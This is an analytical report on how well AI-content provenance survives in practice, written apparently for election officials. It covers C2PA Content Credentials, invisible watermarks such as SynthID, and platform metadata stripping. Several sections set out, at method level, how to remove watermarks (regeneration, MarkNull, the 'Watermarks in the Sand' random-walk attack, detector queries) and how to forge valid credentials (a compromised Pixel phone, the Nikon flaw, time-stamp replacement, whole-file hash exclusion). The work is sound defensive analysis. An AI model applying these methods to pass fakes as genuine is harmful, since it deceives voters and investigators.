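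*Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 2 December that Instagram will stop recommending users who don't label realistic AI images and videos. In August, its labelling rule covered video and audio but not images. Instagram admits its systems will sometimes be wrong and lets creators ask for a review. The new rule gives ordinary creators a good reason to label their work, but it will do less about people who strip the marks from a fake and hope Instagram doesn't notice.

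### Why platforms delete metadata

Platforms have three ordinary reasons to delete metadata, and none of them requires bad intent.

**Re-encoding.** Re-encoding breaks the match between a credential and its file, and it often drops the metadata altogether, because software that writes a new image file may leave metadata out unless set to keep it. Cloudflare, which resizes and delivers images for websites, acknowledges that this frequently stripped Content Credentials, even when a news organisation had used a C2PA camera and C2PA editing software.

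A Content Credential makes a file larger because it contains certificates and sometimes thumbnails of earlier versions. The added data is negligible next to a video but can be large next to a preview image that a platform sends millions of times.

A photo's metadata can include the place, the time and the camera's serial number. When platforms delete it, they protect a protester who posts a picture from home without knowing this. I would not want an election authority to ask platforms to stop deleting metadata.

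Privacy, though, is a reason to delete particular fields, such as location, but not the code for "made by AI". C2PA also lets a later signer remove a sensitive item from an earlier record and note the removal. Re-encoding and file size explain why a platform drops the original credential, but the platform could still read the credential first, label the post and sign a short record of its own. TikTok, a very large platform, already does at least part of this in its downloads.

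### What platforms have promised

According to C2PA, which writes the standard, Google and Meta joined its steering committee in 2024. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had also joined and had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That total includes labels from creators and from watermarks, and it doesn't show how many AI items TikTok missed. X is not a member because Twitter left after Elon Musk bought it.

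Coalition membership has been a poor guide to how a platform handles credentials. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, all sat on the steering committee when The Washington Post found that their platforms removed the credential from its Sora video. In September 2026 X, which was not a member, labelled 41% of test uploads, while TikTok, which was, labelled neither of OpenAI's files.

Most of the specific promises are to read a credential and show a label, not to keep the credential in the file. LinkedIn and TikTok promised in 2024 to use Content Credentials to label AI video, and Meta promised the same for AI images. Meta now also plans to use them to label camera footage on Instagram as authentic, starting with material from Google's Pixel phones, according to IT Brief New Zealand. A capture credential cannot prove that footage is authentic.

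Most promises to keep the record itself come from companies other than social networks. Cloudflare now lets customers preserve credentials. Google Photos adds a new credential when someone edits a JPEG that already has one. Young and colleagues want social networks to let users download the full manifest, so that investigators can see which part of a picture someone edited. But Young told Biometric Update that it isn't possible to stop certain platforms from stripping provenance signals.

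A platform that discards or ignores marks therefore turns marked content into unmarked content every day, without any hostile act. If the official's only copy of the candidate video came from social media, the official should expect it to have no credential, whether the video is real or fake. The official should ask whoever first posted it to send the original file by a method that does not compress it. An election authority should also repeat the upload test a few weeks before polling day on the platforms its voters use, because Instagram's results changed completely between March and September.

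## Testing whether marks survive deliberate removal

Someone who wants an unmarked copy of the candidate video may only have to upload it to a platform and download it again. Removing a Content Credential without a platform is just as easy, taking seconds and no skill. Screenshots and screen recordings create new files from the pixels on the screen, so they don't carry over the original's metadata. Re-saving a picture in software that ignores C2PA usually removes the credential too.

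Visible watermarks are nearly as easy to remove. Young and colleagues cite press reports that one of Google's image models was very good at erasing them in March 2025, and that tools for removing the visible mark on OpenAI's Sora videos became widespread online that October. Invisible watermarks are therefore the only common marks that take real effort to remove.

### How attackers remove a watermark

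To remove a watermark, an attacker has to push its signal below the detector's threshold without spoiling the picture.

The crudest way to remove a watermark is to distort the picture by compressing, blurring or brightening it, or by adding noise. Developers expect this and design their watermarks to survive it.

Regeneration uses another AI model to rebuild the picture. The model keeps the scene but redraws the fine detail, where many watermarks are embedded. Newer regeneration methods also search for small changes to the model's compressed version of the picture that weaken the watermark without altering the scene.

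An attacker who can use the detector has a further option, which is to send it many pictures and learn from its answers.

Adding a second watermark can also erase the first. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) tested eight attacks against six watermarks and found that overwriting was an easy way to remove them. Young and colleagues warn that people can watermark a file only so many times before detection errors rise, so an editing app that adds its own mark may unintentionally weaken the AI mark already there.

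### Results on images

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted a watermark removal contest in 2024. Young and colleagues cite the winning entry as an example of near-perfect removal with little loss of quality.

In *MarkNull* (2026), Cao, Li and colleagues tested removal methods on nine research watermarks, using 100 images for each. Their own method needs neither access to the detector nor information about the watermark. For the eight watermarks that carry a string of bits, they measured the share of bits that could still be read correctly, where guessing would score about 50%. They also tried to remove SynthID from 20 images made by Google's Imagen 3, then asked Gemini whether it could still find the mark.

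| Attack | Average bit accuracy, eight research watermarks | SynthID images on which removal succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Five ordinary distortions | 90% to 95% | Not tested |
| Rebuilding by a compression model | 80% | 0 of 20 |
| Rebuilding by an image generator | 79% | 20 of 20 |
| Slow, optimised changes to the picture itself | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Four more elaborate methods that use an image generator | 57% to 65% | 20 of 20 for each |
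| MarkNull | 53% | 20 of 20 |
| MarkNull, fast version | 57% | 20 of 20 |

How well a removal method works against one watermark doesn't reliably predict how well it will work against another. The optimised changes to the picture barely affected the research watermarks but removed SynthID every time. Google has not published its detector's code, so outsiders can't easily find out why.

With only 20 images, a method that works 86% of the time would still succeed on all of them about 5% of the time. The images also came from one older model, and Google can change its watermark. Even so, eight of the nine methods succeeded on every image, so SynthID probably does not resist a capable attacker.

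At a mild setting that still removed SynthID every time, the attack changed a typical pixel by about 14 brightness levels out of 255, calculated from the reported error. Viewers could probably see some differences if they compared the two versions side by side, but viewers of a fake won't have the original.

### Results on video and audio

Cao and colleagues also attacked two research watermarks for video, using 20 clips of 16 frames each. They applied the older image attacks to each frame separately. Rebuilding the frames with a compression model left bit accuracy at 94% or more. MarkNull lowered it to 47% for one watermark and 50% for the other. Its fast version lowered it to 49% for one but only to 76% for the other.

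One older attack failed because it pushed bit accuracy too low, to 17%. With 83% of the bits wrong, the defender can flip every bit and read the message.

These clips were 256 pixels square and lasted a second or two. The candidate video is 40 seconds long, and flicker between altered frames might reveal the tampering. The experiment also didn't test SynthID's video watermark, so the image result suggests only that the video watermark may be vulnerable too.

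The evidence on audio is thinner. Young and colleagues cite 2025 research that removed speech watermarks almost completely with minimal damage to the sound. OpenAI now puts SynthID in supported audio, but the 2025 result does not show how well SynthID would hold up.

Language may also affect whether marks survive. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven major watermark benchmarks and found only one that compared languages, an audio benchmark covering 25 of them. In that benchmark, Georgian and Esperanto had unusual miss rates, depending on the watermark and on how the testers altered the sound. The main image benchmark leaves out the compression used by WeChat and LINE. An authority should therefore be careful about applying published robustness figures to its own voters' languages and apps.

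### What a public detector gives away

Anyone can ask Gemini to check a file for SynthID. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that organisations could also register for early access to a programming interface that would let them check files in bulk. California now requires large AI providers to offer a public tool for detecting content their systems generate.

The election official needs such tools, but they also help the faker, who can run the same check before posting and try again to remove the mark if it is still there.

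In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) studied research watermarks that hide a message in the random numbers from which an image generator starts. In one common design, the message determines whether each number is positive or negative. The detector estimates the starting numbers from the finished picture, reads their signs and tolerates a limited number of errors. An attacker who knows this rule can make small changes to the picture that target those signs.

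An earlier defence hid the rule by mixing the numbers with a secret matrix, *A*. The detector reverses the mixing before it reads the signs. An attacker who doesn't know *A* can't tell which changes matter. The defence's inventors proved that such an attacker does no better than someone adding random noise, but their proof assumed that the attacker had no access to the detector.

Lee and Chang showed that an attacker who can send the detector a large batch of queries can reconstruct the matrix *A*. Because *A* protects every picture, one reconstruction exposes them all. Limits on queries per account may not prevent this, because an attacker can prepare the whole batch in advance and divide it among many accounts.

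Their replacement gives each picture a fresh, one-time transformation and uses *A* only to conceal the information needed to reverse it. The guarantee compares an attacker with random noise. If the attacker may change the starting numbers by an amount σ, the chance of removing the mark is at most

P(random noise of size √2 · σ removes it) + a negligible term.

Knowing how the scheme works and being able to query a detector therefore help an attacker no more than being allowed about 41% more noise. This is real progress, but the guarantee has two large conditions. The attacker must send all the queries in one batch before receiving the picture to attack, and must keep the changes within the limit σ. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who redraws the picture more freely.

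Lee and Chang tested their attack and their replacement on two Stable Diffusion models. SynthID works differently, adding its mark to a finished picture, so their attack does not show that Google's public checker leaks its secrets. Young and colleagues recommend safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before any company opens a watermark detector to the public. A company with several watermarks could keep one private, and a fake that passed the public check might still fail the private one.

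### The "Watermarks in the Sand" argument

These experiments leave open whether a better watermark could withstand deliberate removal. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes, such as compression or small edits to each pixel.

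Their proof gives the attacker two abilities:

- **Judging quality.** The attacker can compute a score, *Q*(*x*, *y*), between 0 and 1, for how well an output *y* answers a request *x*. This is plausible because judging a picture is usually easier than making one. The attacker could even ask the watermarked model to do it.
- **Making small random changes.** Each change must have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality, and a long chain of such changes must be able to reach any other output that is just as good.

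The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker asks the model for *x* and receives a watermarked output, *y*.
2. The attacker makes a small random change, such as redrawing one patch of the picture, to get *y*′.
3. If *Q*(*x*, *y*′) is at least as high as before, the attacker keeps *y*′. Otherwise the attacker discards it and tries another change.
4. After enough repetitions, the result hardly depends on the starting point. It is close to a random pick from all outputs of at least the original quality.
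5. A useful detector must rarely flag content that its model did not make. If its false alarm rate is ε, it will flag a random pick with a probability of about ε or less, so the watermark has almost certainly gone.

The attacker does not need the secret key or any knowledge of how the watermark works. The result does not have to resemble the original, as long as it is equally good for the purpose. Someone faking the candidate video, for example, could use any 40 seconds that show a convincing bribe.

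Making good outputs so rare that the chain of changes cannot move from one to another would avoid the argument, but the watermark would fail too. If a request has only one right answer, as in some mathematics problems, the model cannot choose a marked version over an unmarked one.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks in Llama 2. The detectors score a text by how many standard deviations it lies above what unmarked writing would produce. The attack reduced the average scores from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the usual cut-off of 1.645. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the originals only slightly better. The attack also worked on two image watermarks.

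The proof does not establish how long removal takes, and the chain of changes might have to be very long. Real judges of quality also make mistakes. In a companion article, *Watermarking in the Sand*, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) called their implementation a proof of concept that was neither perfect nor very efficient. The proof does not rule out weak watermarks, and it does not apply to signatures, which use a different kind of mathematics.

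Edelman and colleagues expected the advantage to shift towards attackers, because better models make content easier to judge and alter without making it easier to watermark. The 2026 image results fit that forecast, although those attacks use shortcuts that the proof does not need.

### Why a robust public watermark is hard to build

An election authority would ideally have a watermark that survives compression and that anyone can check without being able to fake it. C2PA signatures are public and hard to forge, but re-encoding breaks them. Ordinary watermarks survive re-encoding, but their owners have to keep the detector private. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) set out to combine robustness with public detection.

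In this design, an image-matching model turns the picture into a list of numbers, *e*, that barely changes when someone resizes or compresses the picture. The owner signs that list with a private key, *s* = Sign(*key*, *e*), and an ordinary watermark hides *e* and *s* in the pixels. Anyone can then extract them, verify *s* with the public key and check that the picture still produces a list close to *e*.

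Fairoze and colleagues proved that this works if all its parts do. The weak part is the matching model, because everyone has a copy and can look for ways to fool it. The researchers tested how well such models tell an altered copy of a picture from a different picture, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. One of the best scored 0.986. After an attacker changed each colour value by at most 4 levels out of 255, it scored 0.057, so it was almost always wrong. An attacker could use this weakness to make a genuine signature appear to fit another picture.

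In 2021 Apple put an image-matching model on its devices to detect known child abuse images, and researchers soon found ways to make unrelated images match.

The study leaves open the possibility of a robust public watermark, because the matching models that performed best also tended to resist attack better, and future ones might be good enough. But the design protects only against forgery and accidental stripping. A finished version would help the official trust a mark that is present, but it would not make it any harder for a determined attacker to destroy the mark.

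### The defenders' reply

Supporters of watermarking can accept most of this and still argue that marks are worth having. OpenAI, for example, describes watermarks as resisting "most modifications", which does not rule out removal.

Researchers are making stronger watermarks. *SERUM* (2026) reports a detector that found its mark more than 99% of the time after each of four removal attacks, with false alarms on 1% of unmarked images. Detection fell to 91% and 88% after two harsher attacks, and to 58% after the most destructive one. The detector had not trained on any of these attacks, which makes the results more convincing. However, the tests did not include MarkNull, an attack published five months later.

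Removing a watermark may also leave evidence. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained detectors to recognise the output of six removal tools. With a target false alarm rate of 1%, each detector caught at least 99% of its tool's output. They then ran 750 images through five of the tools. Only one image lost its watermark, stayed close enough to the original and escaped detection.

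This is the most encouraging finding here for defenders, but it depends on knowing the removal tool. Each detector was trained on thousands of examples of the tool's output, and the experiment did not test detectors on tools they were not trained on. Goonatilake and Ateniese also showed that removal without any trace is possible in theory, under idealised assumptions.

False alarms are also a problem when few of the scanned pictures have been through a removal tool. Suppose a platform scans a million ordinary pictures and 1,000 that have been through a known removal tool. It would correctly flag about 990 of the 1,000 but also wrongly flag 10,000 of the ordinary ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be right. A flag is more likely to be right when a forensic examiner is checking a single file that there is already reason to doubt.

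Many fakers don't try to remove marks. In the summer of 2026, a fake image of US senator Mitch McConnell circulated while he was out of public view after going to hospital. People screenshotted it and reposted it on several platforms. Google's SynthID watermark was still readable and exposed the fake, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

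### Durable credentials

A watermark can hold only a little information, while a Content Credential can hold a full history but is easy to strip. Durable credentials combine them. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* explains the approach, which Adobe has implemented with its open-source watermark, TrustMark:

1. The software that signs the file also keeps a copy of the credential in an online store.
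2. It hides an identifier for that copy in the picture as a watermark.
3. If someone strips the credential, a checker reads the watermark and uses the identifier to fetch the stored copy.
4. The checker compares the picture with a fingerprint inside the signed credential, in case somebody has copied the watermark from another picture.

This repairs much of the damage platforms do by accident. A checker could recover the history of a photograph that a social network had compressed, as long as the watermark survived and the store was online. Young and colleagues warn that attackers could overload a checking service just before releasing a time-sensitive fake, which would be a serious problem five days before an election.

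### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues worked out how confident a checker could be in a recovered record. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a company makes the content, signs it on its own secure servers, adds a watermark, stores a fingerprint and links all three to a database. Of the 60 combinations of results they listed that a checker might see after various attacks and errors, only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the company signed and that its record was unchanged.

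| State of the credential attached to the file | Combinations | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present, and its hash matches the file | 16 | 16 |
| Present, but its hash does not match | 22 | 2 |
| Missing | 22 | 2 |

Those 20 results occur only when the attached credential is valid and matches the file, or when the watermark leads to a stored credential whose hash matches the file.

Requiring a hash match greatly limits the watermark route. The hash still matches if someone deletes or replaces the credential and leaves the rest of the file untouched, but not after someone takes a screenshot or a platform compresses the file. The watermark may then still lead to the right record, but Young and colleagues rate that result as low confidence because whoever re-encoded the file may also have altered it.

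They advise giving such results to forensic investigators rather than showing them to the public. A result could still help an election official decide where to look next, for example if the candidate video led back to a stored record with an earlier date or a thumbnail of a different scene.

Recovery fails once the watermark is gone, because nothing else in the file identifies the stored record. A fingerprint search might still find a similar picture, but that only gives an investigator a lead. The durable credential therefore lasts only as long as its watermark, and anyone who can remove SynthID-like marks can probably break its link to the stored record too.

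A third of the combinations give high confidence, but that doesn't mean a third of files will. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable marks until more people use C2PA.

### What removal costs

California requires marks on AI output to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues say that such marks are not technically feasible. It is useful for an election authority to consider how much effort each kind of faker will make to remove them.

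Watermarks work best against people who don't try to remove them. Someone who generates a picture with a mainstream tool and posts it as a joke or out of anger will probably leave the watermark in place, and a screenshot will not remove it.

Having to remove a mark slows down people with some motivation but little skill. EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union publication, notes that internet users have published tools that supposedly remove SynthID, but a user can't be sure that a given tool works. One of the nine methods that Cao and colleagues tried failed on every image. Others damage the picture or leave traces that an examiner might recognise. A public detector takes away much of this uncertainty.

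A skilled attacker needs little time or computing power to remove a mark. The fast version of MarkNull takes half a second per image on one data-centre chip and uses about 6 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have. At 25 frames a second, the 40-second candidate video has 1,000 frames, so processing them one at a time would take a little over eight minutes. Preparing the attack and fixing any flicker would take longer, but almost certainly less than five days.

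An intelligence service or a campaign volunteer with a good graphics card has no watermark to remove if they use an open-weight model that doesn't add one.

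## Checking whether a hostile signer can obtain a valid credential

Someone with an unmarked fake can also obtain a capture credential for it. A hostile state may think this worth the effort, because an official who sees a valid capture credential on the candidate video has a reason to stop investigating. None of the routes in the table requires breaking the cryptography.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Why the checks pass |
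|---|---|---|
| Compromised device | Control of a phone or camera that can already sign | The signature is genuine, and the validator cannot tell that the picture never came through the lens |
| Stolen or revoked key | A key that an honest signer has lost control of | Many validators do not ask whether the signer's certificate is still good |
| Omission | An ordinary C2PA editing tool | Every statement in the record may be true, but the record leaves out the use of AI |
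| State influence over a certificate authority | An authority on the trust list that will serve the state's own products | The signature, the certificate and the trust list all agree |

### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators whose work has to be trustworthy. Within days Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned the camera, found that it would sign a file that mixed signed and unsigned photos if he used its multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

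The suspension stopped new users from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Horshack used the same flaw to make his camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) stresses that the signed file was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen.

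Nikon then told its users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between launch and suspension. That was the right response, but it also meant that honest photographers lost the credentials on their real pictures from those nine days.

Revoking the certificates did not stop the fakes from passing validation, because validation tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, as PetaPixel reported. When Horshack forced the check, his fakes failed it. He also showed that other checking sites still accepted the images, according to *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle*, a column on the German technology site heise online.

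The problem remained months later. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running Horshack's AI image through two validators that C2PA lists as conforming. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid, and a tool called Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate, a step the paper dates to November 2025. An election official with only Adobe's result would have had no sign of the revocation.

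### Forging photographs on a phone that passes its checks

Phones should be harder to fool than Nikon's camera. Google's Pixel Camera app reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating that C2PA defines, and Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, added that only Android apps could reach it on a phone. The security researcher David Buchanan picked Android for that reason. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published on 25 August, explains why full control of such a phone is enough to forge a photograph:

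1. The signing key sits in a separate security chip. The chip never releases it, even to someone who controls the rest of the phone.
2. Before Google's servers issue a key, the phone has to attest that its startup software is locked, that its operating system is the manufacturer's own, and that it has recent security updates. An owner who unlocks the phone in the official way fails this test.
3. An attacker who takes control through a security flaw leaves all three of those facts unchanged. The phone passes, and Google issues the key.
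4. The attacker then poses as the camera app and asks the chip to sign a picture from somewhere else. The chip has no way to know where the picture came from.

Android's attestation therefore detects owners who openly remove the manufacturer's restrictions, but not those who break in. The attacker never needs to extract the key. Buchanan signed an AI-generated image that a public validator accepted as an unedited photograph from Pixel Camera. He also posted a video that YouTube wrongly labelled as captured with a camera.

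Android's designers expected updates to keep them ahead of attackers. Google patches a known flaw, then refuses keys to phones that have not installed the patch. Buchanan objects that free tools could break into fully updated Pixel phones when he published, and he partly blames AI for how quickly people now find such flaws. He first used a cheap attack on the phone's hardware. Updates mostly cannot stop such attacks, although one Samsung update did block his method.

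His argument that governments could forge signatures does not depend on any public tool. Governments and phone-forensics companies can collect flaws and keep them secret, so nobody patches them. He notes that these are "exactly the groups you *don't* want" to have this ability.

Buchanan's title is broader than his evidence, since he attacked Android phones and not cameras from Sony, Leica or Canon. Some readers on Hacker News, a technology forum, also objected that very few people would break into a phone just to sign a fake. One reply was that a website could sign other people's fakes on a single compromised phone. Nobody has shown such a website in operation, but an intelligence agency that wants a credential for one video does not need the website.

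### How Google, C2PA and Apple responded

Buchanan had reported the problems at least 90 days before he published. On the day of his post, YouTube's "captured with a camera" label disappeared from his video, and he assumed that Google had removed it by hand. He replaced the video with another forgery. Eight days later, Google also began showing Content Credentials in its Messages app, where users can open a file's history. Sood (2026) notes in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the feature does not tell users whether a picture is real.

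Google does warn on its YouTube help page, quoted in the Hacker News discussion, that the simpler trick of filming a screen could produce footage that receives the camera label. Google expects manufacturers to keep developing ways to detect this, but gives no date.

C2PA's security notes discuss an attacker who feeds false data into a camera between the lens and the processor. They treat as out of scope any attack that C2PA classes as bypassing the ordinary security of other technology, which would probably include a break-in to Android. This is a reasonable boundary for a standards body, but an official who relies on a credential made on a phone also relies on that phone's security.

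Two weeks after Buchanan's post, Apple announced Reference Image with the iPhone 18 Pro. The feature signs the picture data at the moment of capture. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomed it. He and his colleagues at WITNESS, a human rights organisation, had been asking for such features since people began dismissing real footage from Syria as false. According to a description quoted on Hacker News, the phone sends the raw image and signatures from the sensor to Apple's servers, which check whether the camera took the picture. If it works that way, an attacker who controls only the operating system should not be able to forge a photograph.

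Before the launch, Buchanan expected Apple's control over hardware and software to give it a significant advantage, and thought attackers might turn to photographing screens. In January, Young and colleagues had written that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results, and had recommended secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside a device's hardware. Buchanan's attack shows that an enclave must do more than protect the key, because an attacker can otherwise choose what the enclave signs.

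### Revoked certificates

A certificate authority revokes a certificate when it learns that someone has stolen or misused the key. Revocation helps only if validators check for it. A validator can ask the authority about a single certificate through a service called OCSP, or it can download a list of every revoked certificate. An OCSP request reveals to the authority which certificate someone is checking, and therefore something about what people look at.

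C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. It also allows only OCSP and forbids certificate revocation lists. Golaszewski and colleagues consider this backwards, because downloading a list doesn't reveal which certificate the reader is checking.

C2PA recommends instead that the signing software fetch the certificate's status and store it in the manifest, either when it signs or later. A thief can leave the status out, and because C2PA only recommends including it, a missing status does not show that anything is wrong.

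According to C2PA, validators can still accept a manifest after its certificate expires or is revoked, and an authority can limit a revocation to signatures from a certain period. This protects a newspaper's archive if a thief later steals its key. But validators rely on trusted time-stamps to tell the newspaper's signatures from the thief's, so any weakness in time-stamps weakens revocation too.

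### Five security goals

The Golaszewski team includes researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, a security consultant who has long criticised C2PA, and an employee of the NSA, which had recommended Content Credentials a year earlier. They read the specification, tried out validators and examined C2PA's scheme for certifying products. They also made the first formal analysis of the standard's core protocols, describing them mathematically and working out what an attacker can do to them.

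C2PA claims two security goals. The researchers added three that they think any provenance system needs.

| Goal | Who set it | Meaning | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | C2PA | Validators detect tampering with the record | Someone with a compromised key can sign a false record, and validators need not check for revocation |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA | Validators detect changes to the bytes that the signature covers | The same attacker can sign a different file |
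| Time-stamp agreement | The researchers | The signer and the validator agree on the time | Anyone can replace the time-stamp without detection |
| Validator consistency | The researchers | Conforming validators with the same version and trust lists give the same answer | Validators contradict each other |
| Strong file integrity | The researchers | Validators detect a change to any byte, including other metadata | Some bytes lie outside the signature |

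The paper concludes that the standard achieves none of the five goals. For the two goals that C2PA set itself, the argument rests mainly on revocation. A defender could reply that the tamper checks still work and that a stolen key is a failure of key management. That may be a fair defense of the cryptography, but the official sees only the validator's result, which is the same whether the cryptography or the key management failed.

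#### Time-stamps

A time-stamp authority signs a statement that the signature *s* existed at time *t*. The signed claim does not refer to this statement, so anyone who holds the file can remove the statement, send *s* to an authority again and insert a new statement with a later time.

If the authority is honest, the new time can only be later than the old one, so *s* did exist by then. But the replacement can make old material look new. A three-year-old recording of the candidate could appear to date from this week, because validators show the replaced date without a warning. Golaszewski and colleagues propose putting signed evidence of the time inside the record itself.

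#### Excluded bytes

The hash skips the credential's own bytes, and the standard lets the signer list other bytes to skip, partly so that people can later remove private details such as a location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS position in the skipped part. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position in a Pixel photo, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without detecting the change.

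A hostile signer can extend the skipped part to the whole file. Buchanan (2026) demonstrates this in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* with a photo of a lottery ticket. He signed the photo with the whole file excluded from the hash, got a trusted time-stamp hours before the draw, and then changed the ticket's numbers to the winning ones after the draw. The stored hash still matched because it was *h* = H(nothing), which is the same for every file. No validator he could find reported anything unusual.

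This means the official can't rely on the time-stamp even to show the latest date the video could have been made. If the signer was dishonest, the pictures may be newer than a genuine time-stamp. An examiner can still detect the deception by reading the list of excluded bytes in the full manifest.

Buchanan says banning exclusions would not work because some formats need them. A PNG image, for example, contains checksums that the software has to correct after it inserts the credential. He proposes that the standard name the parts of each format that a signer may exclude, and that validators reject any other exclusion.

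#### Contradictory validators and later versions

Tools sometimes gave different results for the same image, both on whether it was valid and on whether AI had made it. The researchers partly blame the conformance programme, through which C2PA certifies products. They found that it set no security requirements for validators and relied largely on companies' own reports, without examining source code.

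C2PA, by contrast, says that the programme allows third-party testing and that certificate authorities weigh evidence of a product's security before issuing certificates. Both accounts could be accurate if applicants supply most of the evidence. Golaszewski and colleagues revised their study's abstract in June 2026, but the full study examined version 0.1 of the programme, so some of its criticism may be out of date.

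Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, released in January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the changes the researchers suggested. According to Young and colleagues, version 2.3 also lets makers of offline devices obtain certificates that reflect how secure the signing environment is, so a validator could show users that a credential came from a weakly protected device. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of the remaining concerns. In October, Buchanan was still citing version 2.4 and could still exclude an entire file.

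Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or other high-stakes uses. They add that credentials can lapse, as one from an Arizona election pilot did within a year. A narrower rule seems enough for an election official, who could use a valid credential to support a public statement about the candidate video only after someone has checked revocation, read the exclusions and compared the results from two validators.

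### A valid signature that leaves out the AI

An attacker may not need a compromised device or key. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight model, and added an invisible watermark that identified them as AI-made. They then signed the images with two kinds of record. The accurate record listed a model as the image's creator. The misleading one listed only an edit in a photo editor and omitted the field for the type of source, which C2PA's specification permits.

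The resulting file has a valid credential that suggests human work and a watermark that indicates AI. Each passes its own check, and the two checks are independent. The researchers call this an "Integrity Clash". To test whether the clash would persist in ordinary use, they compressed or cropped the watermarked images, or simulated screenshots of them, before signing.

Their remedy is to run both checks and compare the answers. It sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including the 1,500 damaged ones.

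The researchers signed with a certificate they had made themselves, so a validator that consulted C2PA's list would have rated the files "Valid" but not "Trusted". To get a "Trusted" rating, an attacker would need a listed product that signs whatever its user imports. The joint check catches only people who leave the watermark in place. Someone who removes it first, or whose model never added one, gets a valid credential with no watermark to contradict it.

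When signals contradict each other, the kind of credential helps show which one is false. Suppose the candidate video has both an AI watermark and a capture credential that matches the file. Adding the watermark after signing would have changed the frames and broken the match, so the watermark was probably there when the device signed. This suggests that the capture was forged or the camera filmed a screen, unless the camera's own AI features added the watermark or the signature didn't cover the frames. With an editing credential, the contradiction is much weaker evidence, because someone could have added the watermark to real footage and then signed the result.

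### Making real footage look synthetic

Planting a mark in this way is what Young and colleagues call a "reversal" attack, which uses a provenance signal to make real content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear real. These attacks exploit how people read the signal, which may itself be technically correct.

If the candidate video is genuine, the campaign's easiest move might be to run it through an AI tool that makes one trivial change, such as smoothing a patch of wall. The tool would record that AI had altered the video. A platform that reads the record would add an AI label, and many viewers would take the label to mean that the meeting never happened. The record would be accurate, so an examiner would find no forgery.

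Young and colleagues mainly recommend that checking sites show where in the picture the edits are and, if possible, thumbnails of the source files. An official who could see that the AI had changed only the wall could defend the rest of the video. Young and colleagues also want regulators that require a visible AI mark to agree on a single design, though they expect people to attack any such mark.

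An opponent could also discredit real footage by altering bytes that the signature doesn't cover. If the GPS position is among them, the opponent could change it to a city the candidate has never visited and circulate that copy. The credential would still validate, and the false location would look like a mistake by whoever made the video.

### Who decides on the trust list

A validator's "Trusted" result depends on the trust list, so a state with influence over one authority on the list could obtain a valid credential without attacking the system. C2PA manages the list through its conformance programme. Its Steering Committee is the governing authority, and a Conformance Task Force runs the programme day to day, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). Certificate authorities and product makers sign a legal agreement with C2PA and supply evidence that they meet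 its requirements. Time-stamp authorities have a separate list, as Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains. A dishonest authority on that list could give a file any date.

C2PA says admission is open to any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets the Certificate Policy, which would include an authority owned by a government. If a hostile state's authority applied and met the requirements, the Steering Committee would have to admit it or find a reason for refusal outside the stated test. Because the committee consists largely of technology companies, neither choice would look neutral. Admitting the authority would make every product it certified "Trusted" worldwide, while refusing it would support the complaint that the standard belongs to a few Western firms and might push the state to build its own.

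A hostile state may not need to control a certificate authority to obtain a valid credential. According to a C2PA description, a product first passes a conformance and security evaluation, and then a listed authority issues its certificate. A company under state pressure could submit a legitimate camera app, pass, and later sign pictures for an intelligence service. A review that doesn't read source code is unlikely to find a hidden function, and no review can find one that the company adds afterwards.

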